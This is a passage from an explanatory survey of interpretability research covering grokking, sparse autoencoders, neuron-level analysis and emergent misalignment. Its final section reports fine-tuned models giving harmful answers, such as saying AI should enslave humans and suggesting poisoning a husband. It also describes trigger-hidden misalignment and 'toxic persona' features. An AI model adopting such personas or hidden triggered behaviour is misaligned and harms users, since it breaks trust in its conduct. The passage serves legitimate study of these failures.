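A similar dispute arose over permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and combine permutations by multiplying the matrices, a generalisation of the rotations in modular addition. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same problem but found circuits that sort permutations into families based on smaller groups within the full group. They presented the disagreement as a warning about interpretability research, because each team believed it had reverse-engineered the network.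 A later paper by Wu and colleagues reconciled the two descriptions.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to settle such disputes is to test how much an explanation helps to prove about a network. Anyone can prove the accuracy of a network for p = 113 by running all 12,769 sums, but this requires no understanding and is impossible for networks that process photographs or text. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes an alternative called compact proofs. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy with less computation.

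*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used mechanistic explanations to prove performance guarantees for one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Using more knowledge of the mechanism shortened the proofs, and the tightness of the guarantee helped to show how faithful an explanation was.

The main obstacle was the small differences between the network and its explanation. Suppose each of 512 neurons differs from its formula by enough to change a score by 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about 0.23. But a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 5.1. That is enough to reverse the correct answer's lead of 2.4 in the five-frequency example. An explanation can therefore be nearly perfect in practice and still prove very little. The paper suggests replacing worst-case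 guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

### Why does training find this solution?

The kernel limit can't explain the circles, because the network's features don't change during training in that limit. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the similarity of two sums under a fixed kernel depends only on whether they share a number. Under that kernel, 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 are no more alike than two sums with different answers.

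Another theory concerns margins. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan summarise a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about wide networks with one intermediate layer whose neurons square their summed inputs. Among such networks with weights of a given size (by a non-standard measure), those with the largest possible margins use every frequency, and each neuron uses only one. Training with weight decay tends to increase margins in the long run. A network that starts with weights of scale α and trains with weak decay λ switches from kernel-like behaviour to a large margin after a time proportional to (log α)/λ, so halving the decay doubles the delay. Morwani and colleagues' theorem does not prove that training reaches the largest possible margin. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which the theorem does not cover, used only five of its 56 frequencies.

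Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the data instead. Adding a fixed number a shifts all the other numbers by the same amount, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift. When the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron therefore grows almost independently. If a neuron's input and output waves have the same size x and line up correctly, then in suitable units

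dx/dt = x² − λx

Suppose x starts at 0.10 for one frequency and 0.08 for another. Without weight decay, the first reaches 1.0 at time 9 and 10 at time 9.9, while the second reaches only 0.29 and 0.38, so a lead of 25% becomes a factor of 26. With weight decay λ of 0.09, the first still grows, but the second shrinks to zero. The equation stops being accurate once x is large, but it shows why a neuron ends up with one frequency and how weight decay removes the others.

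He et al. proved a similar result, in which the winning frequency depends on the size and alignment of each frequency in the starting weights. This probably explains why researchers can't derive a list of frequencies such as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 from the task. Renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the task distinguishes between them.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks with random labels on 10% of the training sums. Without weight decay, a network memorised all the training sums and got no new ones right. With a small amount of weight decay, it learned the rule but still memorised the wrong labels. With five times that amount, it learned the rule without memorising the wrong labels. With ten times that small amount, training failed.

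These proofs all leave a gap. He and colleagues' main analysis covers training on the complete table, so it explains which features form but not generalisation, because there are no unseen sums. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result on single neurons to every finite group, but has the same limitation. Earlier mean-field analyses described how frequencies grow, but not the competition within individual neurons. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that accuracy on unseen sums rises, but only from specially constructed starting weights, not the random ones used in their experiments.

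### Is the delay part of the explanation?

Most explanations of the delay also involve weight decay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared networks with different overall weight sizes. Training loss was low at any size above a threshold, but test loss was low only within a limited range of sizes. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data immediately but generalise only once its weights have shrunk. By changing the size of the weights, *Omnigrok* produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

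*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that achieves the same performance with smaller weights. The account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset below a critical size, and a network trained on a dataset near that size may generalise only partly.

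But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without it, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. The delay seems to arise whenever a model can fit its training data faster than it can find the pattern, so explaining the delay does not by itself explain why there is a pattern the network can find.

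### Predicting the features in advance

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, December 2026) separates the two problems most clearly. It used group theory to calculate, before training, which features a network would need. The main task was combining permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so each row of the network's input weights is a point in 120 dimensions. The paper showed that a particular set of 16 dimensions should be enough, and that one other set is equally good.

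Ordinary networks fitted the training data in about 390 steps and generalised after a median of 64,050 steps. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the weights to the 16 dimensions, networks generalised after 150 steps, before they had finished fitting the training data. Networks whose weights were restricted to 16 random dimensions could not fit even the training data.

They could also predict how restricting a network would limit its accuracy. For example, one feature records only whether a permutation is even or odd. A network restricted to this feature can only narrow each answer down to 60 possibilities, so its accuracy over the whole table can't exceed 1/60, regardless of its size or training time. Across 157 restricted set-ups of this general kind, final accuracy was on average within 3% of the calculated maximum.

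To test whether unrestricted networks were learning the same features, Jeong and colleagues paused training at step 5,000 and rotated the networks' weights towards the 16 predicted dimensions. This shortened the remaining delay by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.1 for an equally large rotation in a random direction. Without intervention, those dimensions typically accounted for about 90% of the input weights' total squared size after training, up from 13% at the start. When networks were trained on small random batches, memorisation and generalisation happened almost together, but the same dimensions still mattered.

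This comes close to predicting, from the task alone, what a network will learn. But the calculation requires the complete table of answers, including those held back for testing, so it is useful for explaining training but not for learning an unknown rule. It also does not explain why networks always learned the same one of the two equally good sets.

### How much of the two questions does this answer?

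Researchers understand what Nanda and colleagues' network learned well enough to replace most of its parts with formulas. They can also explain why the trained network gets new sums right. It adds by rotation, which works for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training set. They can only partly explain why training produces this method. Theorists can derive the waves, the competition between frequencies and the best possible margins, but nobody has proved the whole sequence for an ordinary network that starts with random weights and is trained on only part of the addition table.

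Even this much was possible because the task's inputs can be listed, its labels follow an exact rule, and mathematicians had already studied that rule's symmetries. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) notes that Gromov wrote down a formula for weights that solve modular addition, and that trained networks resemble it. Slightly different arithmetic is harder. Power and colleagues' networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. A proposed rule for which polynomials ordinary networks can learn has experimental support but no proof.

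Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of manual work for a network with one main circuit, and larger models have many. Jeong and colleagues' method requires the network to receive each permutation as its own symbol. If the permutations first pass through an ordinary encoder, as the contents of a photograph would, the symmetry is no longer visible in the inputs and the calculation does not apply.

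## Which concepts have been found in large models?

Jeong and colleagues listed in advance the features a model needs for permutations. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers have to search for features in the model's activity. They have found directions or single neurons that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Titanic and the phrase "do it yourself", and others that link a city to its state. Changing some of these directions or neurons changes the model's answers. Researchers disagree about which parts of a network to search. From 2023 most of them extracted features with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026 several groups reported that most neurons could be interpreted.

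### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer with d neurons can store many more than d features as overlapping directions. The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to recover those directions. It takes the layer's activity x, which is a list of d numbers, and calculates a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets W, b and c. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from fixed directions v₁, v₂, …, one for each entry in f:

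x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

These directions form the dictionary, and fᵢ is the strength of item i. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

over many recorded activities. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, makes strong or numerous items expensive, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Potts (2026) explains in *Methodological disaster zone* that the task would be almost trivial without the penalty. The list f is longer than x, so the autoencoder could learn to copy its input, and the dictionary would be no easier to read than the neurons. The triangle that stores three features in two neurons shows how the penalty helps. The activity for the second feature is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary made of the neurons' directions and their opposites needs two items to rebuild it, with a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the feature's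 own direction needs only one, with a strength of 1. If features usually occur alone, the penalty therefore favours the directions the network uses.

The penalty also distorts the result. If x consists of a single item at strength 1, the loss is smallest when f is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder rebuilds the item at 90% of its strength. Later designs are meant to avoid this. One keeps only the k strongest items and sets the rest to zero. Another calculates separately whether an item is present and how strong it is.

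At this stage a dictionary item is only a numbered direction. To label it, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where else the item will be active. They can also artificially strengthen the item and see how the model's behaviour changes.

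### From a one-layer model to Claude

Two studies from 2023 suggested that individual neurons were very hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* examined a small one-layer language model and rated its neurons from 0 to 14 for interpretability. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic found the features it extracted with dictionary learning much easier to interpret. The other study came from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which used a language model to explain neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

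In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model, Claude. One item in the dictionary was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers strengthened it, rebuilt the layer's activity from the altered list and put the result back into the model, which then mentioned the bridge or related things in all its answers. This showed that the item's direction affects what Claude writes about, but not how Claude uses it in ordinary conversation or how many of Claude's concepts the dictionary had missed.

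Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford University, says that for about ten months after that, people treated sparse autoencoders and interpretability as the same thing. He had objected in August 2024 that there was no record of empirical successes to justify focusing so heavily on one method.

### What the dictionaries missed

A dictionary never rebuilds the activity perfectly, and small errors can matter a lot. Researchers often reported "loss recovered", which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activity. For example, if a model has a loss of 2, deletion raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 2.4, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed instead measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the model using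 the reconstruction. He estimated that inserting a single leading autoencoder typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The estimate relied on extrapolating the Chinchilla scaling law. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, agreed with the general point but said the right scaling curve is hard to find. Bushnaq also noted that a dictionary might capture only half, or a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Tracing a whole circuit requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can degrade the model further.

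Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which features are real. Potts points out that the L1 penalty can be the same whether one item represents a concept or several items share it. Suppose a network represents terriers and spaniels almost identically. One "dog" item with a strength of 1 incurs the same penalty as separate items for the two breeds, because each photograph activates only one of them. A larger dictionary has room for the separate items, and splitting lets it capture small differences between breeds. Dictionaries of different sizes can therefore give different lists of concepts for the same network. Dictionaries of the same size can also give different lists if they are trained from different random starting weights.

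Sparsity can also produce items whose labels are misleading. Suppose the word "short" activates two perpendicular directions, one for words beginning with S and one for the word itself, each with a strength of 1. Using a separate item for each direction gives a total penalty of 2. A single item that points halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41, so using it lowers the penalty. The item for words beginning with S is then inactive for "short", although it is active for most other S-words. Researchers call this absorption. Somebody who reads only the passages where the S item is most active would conclude that it detects S-words and miss the exceptions.

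Researchers also obtained plausible-looking items from networks with random weights, probably for the same reason that probes found sentiment in an untrained BERT. So the fact that an item is easy to label is, on its own, weak evidence that the network learned a concept.

The practical tests were disappointing too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes on a model's own activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used dictionary items. This is not very surprising, because the autoencoder calculates its list of dictionary items from that activity, so the list cannot contain more information than the activity and usually contains less. A probe is also trained on labelled examples of exactly what it should detect. On AxBench, a benchmark that Potts helped to create, sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines at steering.

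### Is the method still useful?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that a probe can find only what someone thought to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find a concept nobody expected. Potts doubts this advantage. The size of the dictionary is fixed, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most common or general concepts in a model. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, researchers have to change the set-up and retrain the autoencoder to tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it.

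Potts estimates that training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing alone. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of recorded model activity. Training thousands of small supervised models is in many respects cheaper than training one large autoencoder, which weakens the case for using autoencoders to explore the concepts a model has learned.

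But he also thinks the field abandoned the method too abruptly, which he compares to declaring carpentry useless after learning that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves. A later paper answered AxBench by showing that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a turn of conversation. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. That could help researchers choose useful features without relying only on their labels.

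The evidence supports using a dictionary to suggest hypotheses that other experiments can test, but not treating it as a complete list of what a model has learned.

### Neurons as a sparse basis

If autoencoders lose information and produce different features each time they are trained, an alternative is to examine neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers had rejected neurons as a unit of analysis after an unfair comparison.

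In a transformer, neurons are grouped in blocks that alternate with attention layers. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector. The block adds up these contributions and passes the sum to later layers. Earlier studies had compared dictionary items with the entries of this sum. But each entry mixes the contributions of all the neurons in the block, so there is no reason for it to correspond to a concept. Arora and colleagues looked at the activations of individual neurons instead, and the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

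Their main test was subject-verb agreement. A model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and plural verbs above singular ones after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this difference in scores, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit and set the rest to their average activation. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and this lead disappears when every neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone produces a lead of 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the lead.

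In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits of dictionary items were no smaller. Part of the improvement came from a better method of ranking neurons, which needed one backward pass through the network instead of the older method's ten. The results also held for two Gemma models. Neurons have the further advantage of leaving no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. A circuit of dictionary items could include an "error term", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild.

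A small circuit can still be hard to understand, since 200 neurons could each do something obscure. So Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. This is better evidence of a concept than a list of passages that activate a neuron, because it shows where the model uses the concept in its computation. But both tasks are narrow, and the grammar test used sentences built from only four templates.

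### The cat and the car

In an informal essay in October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the much broader argument that neural networks are "already clean" and that he and others had misread the original evidence against neurons. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. He also reconsidered a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and presented in *Zoom In*. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata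 now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. If that is right, the circuit isn't an example of superposition, because storing a feature this way is useful only if the network can recover it.

He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser concepts rather than combinations of unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into particular kinds.

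These experiments seriously challenge the claim that superposition made InceptionV1 hard to interpret. They are compatible with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose toy networks showed that superposition can occur when features are rare and independent. Features in photographs are related, and a network with too few neurons can save space by merging similar features. Cammarata's retrained networks suggest that image classifiers do this, but language models have to be tested separately.

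### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a function that removes most of the negative part of one of them (the "gate"), and multiplies the results. The product can be positive or negative. If the output vector is w, an activation of 3 adds 3w to the signal passed to later layers, while an activation of −3 subtracts 3w. The two signs can respond to different inputs and have different effects, so Cammarata considers them separately. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimate more favourable than a count of whole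 neurons would, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which what a neuron detects expands in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated, but if it developed in steps, its history explains the grouping. If superposition had grouped them, the grouping would reveal almost nothing about the concepts, because many other groupings would have worked nearly as well.

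A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story about how a finished neuron developed could be wrong. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are better evidence because they show the order in which a neuron acquired its responses.

The 90% depends on several choices about what to count, which Cammarata discusses openly:

- **How weak an activation to include.** A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. With a high threshold it has one job, and with a low one it has several related jobs.
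- **How to set the threshold.** One could examine the top 1% of a neuron's activations, or only those above half its maximum. If the neuron is strongly active for one token in 10,000, the top 1% consists almost entirely of weak activations.
- **What counts as one thing.** Two closely related idioms in different languages could be one job or two.
- **Which way to look.** Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

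When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He considers all these numbers rough indications and says he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

The models, the tools and the definition of success were all different in 2023, so the contrast with that year's 1.7% does not measure how much networks have changed. The low figure reflected the failure of an early method's automatic explanations, while the high one is a judgement about how many functions a pole has.

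### Can a description predict a neuron?

Goodfire published more systematic tests on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its rare, extreme activations, so a description of only those can still cover much of what the neuron does.

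The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, tracing which earlier neurons had activated it and how later ones used its output. Most neurons had only one role in these circuits, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second role involving tornadoes. The researchers concluded that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but that neurons usually had few roles.

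AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether it was good enough to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
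- Text written to match the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most informative of these because it tests the description inside the working model. The 95% is less impressive because random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron is active in them. The judge would then wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flagged correctly.

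The independent research group inneratom-ai checked the first result on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They counted how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
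|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The smallest Gemma model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, both well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference comes from the type of model. Goodfire's figure left out an additional expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire used, and has not tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

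Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts where such behaviour appears.

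### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these descriptions depend on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) concentrated instead on what a neuron contributes when it is active, translating output vectors into the words they make more likely. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron made "John" more likely, but an automatic description based on its inputs did not mention the name.

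In the samples studied, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs but seems to have a single meaning when judged by its output. The output may matter more for explaining a particular answer, but a complete explanation would also have to cover why the neuron became active.

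Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly, but that most of those neurons represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across a network and still be interpretable.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are in practice. They selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to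 models. In detection, then, neurons have much the same weakness as dictionary items, but researchers get them without training a second network.

### Why naming neurons is not enough

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defended interpretability against outside sceptics, arguing that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them. But he told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. In the same report, as *Media Monitor* summarises it, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook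 much.

Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% and Cammarata's of about 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata estimated the share of neuron poles with one main function, while Hilton estimated how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for the latter, so Hilton's figure is best taken as a judgement of scale.

In the network that learned modular addition, a single frequency accounted for most of the activity in each of 433 neurons, about 85% of the total of 512. Knowing each neuron's frequency would not be enough to tell that the network was adding, or how it selected one of 113 possible answers. To explain that, researchers had to work out how the neurons combined cosines and sines, and why their unwanted contributions cancelled.

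A language model has far more to combine. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a typical token, even when a small loss of accuracy is allowed. If each affected just ten others, explaining one token would involve nearly three million connections. The explanation would also have to cover attention, which neuron labels do not describe. When Tigges and colleagues simulated a neuron from its description, the rest of the model was running normally. Replacing all the neurons with their descriptions would be a much harder test, because the errors would accumulate.

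Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the team now gives more weight to nearer-term safety work.

Readable neurons would still be a considerable advance, because they would give researchers stable parts to study, unlike a dictionary that changes each time someone trains it. In the ship classifier, researchers might find one neuron for hulls and another for water, both accurately labelled. To predict how the network would classify a ship in dry dock, they would still have to trace how both neurons affect the final scores and find out which has more influence when there is a hull but no water.

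## Can anyone predict what a language model will generalise from its training?

People constantly ask language models to do things that their training did not cover. The question about generalisation has therefore shifted from how a model handles new examples of the same kind as its training examples to which rule it will follow in an unfamiliar situation when several rules fit its training data equally well. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, observe that models learn the behaviour in their training data fairly reliably, but that what they then do elsewhere has repeatedly surprised researchers.

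### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known surprise came in February 2025 from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security weakness. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers on other subjects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that it said AI should enslave humans and suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was tired of their husband. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

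On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. On a larger set the rate was 5.9%, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Several rules fit the 6,000 examples, including "write insecure code", "harm users who ask for code" and "be malicious". The controls, which Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, described in a talk, help to show what mattered:

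- **Secure code.** Models fine-tuned on secure answers showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it.
- **Insecure code on request.** When the users in the examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason, there was almost no misalignment. The weaknesses in the code were therefore not enough either.
- **A jailbroken model.** The researchers also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. It behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

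The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and stronger in GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. It could also be hidden, because models that learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

Betley called the discovery "totally accidental". The team had been testing whether models could describe their own behaviour, and became suspicious when the insecure-code model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. Before publication, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the respondents rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking before publication reduces the risk of hindsight bias, although a surprise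 rating is less exact than a probability forecast.

### Did fine-tuning strengthen a persona?

Researchers at OpenAI proposed that the model had learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text. Making a malicious character more active would make insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss. Since the same character affects answers on other subjects, the model would become malicious in general. If this is right, a direction in the model's activity should represent the character and affect behaviour both before and after fine-tuning.

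Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a direction using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2.1 million items. They recorded GPT-4o's activity on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 items whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in the original model. The item that affected misalignment most was usually active for quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones.

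The item could also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activity had already risen when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the usual questions revealed no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and selected the items by their effect on it.

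Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining.

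A stricter test is to identify the persona before any fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in the model's activity. The differences for medicine, code and two other subjects overlapped considerably. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

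The second result is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the directions cause that behaviour to generalise.

### Why not learn the narrow rule?

The persona account is incomplete, because a model could also fit the training data by being malicious only when it writes code. Evans points out that nothing in the data discourages the model from being malicious in general, since every example shows bad behaviour. This explains why training can produce the general behaviour, but not why it produces that instead of the narrow one.

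Anna Soligo and colleagues offered a reason in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. If so, ordinary changes to the training procedure should make little difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for changing the step size. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other subjects. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum, so a narrow solution could still exist elsewhere.

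Another possible reason for the preference is that the general solution occupies more of parameter space, as degenerate minima do in singular learning theory. Nadaf checked whether the loss was unusually flat along the persona directions. It rose with the square of the distance, as near an ordinary minimum, and about seven times as steeply as along random directions. Flatness therefore does not explain the preference, at least in this model.

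### Misalignment and distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and that these prompts can be identified from the original model's activity. They reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to the test prompts for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers.

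This figure overstates how well the method predicts a single answer, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed in a test with random tokens. Adding them to the end of a prompt changed the model's answers considerably, but the correlation with distance was only about −0.1.

Their other experiments are harder for the persona account to absorb:

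- Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.
- In one model, the directions linked to misalignment were similar after fine-tuning on medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 is identical), but unrelated after medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).
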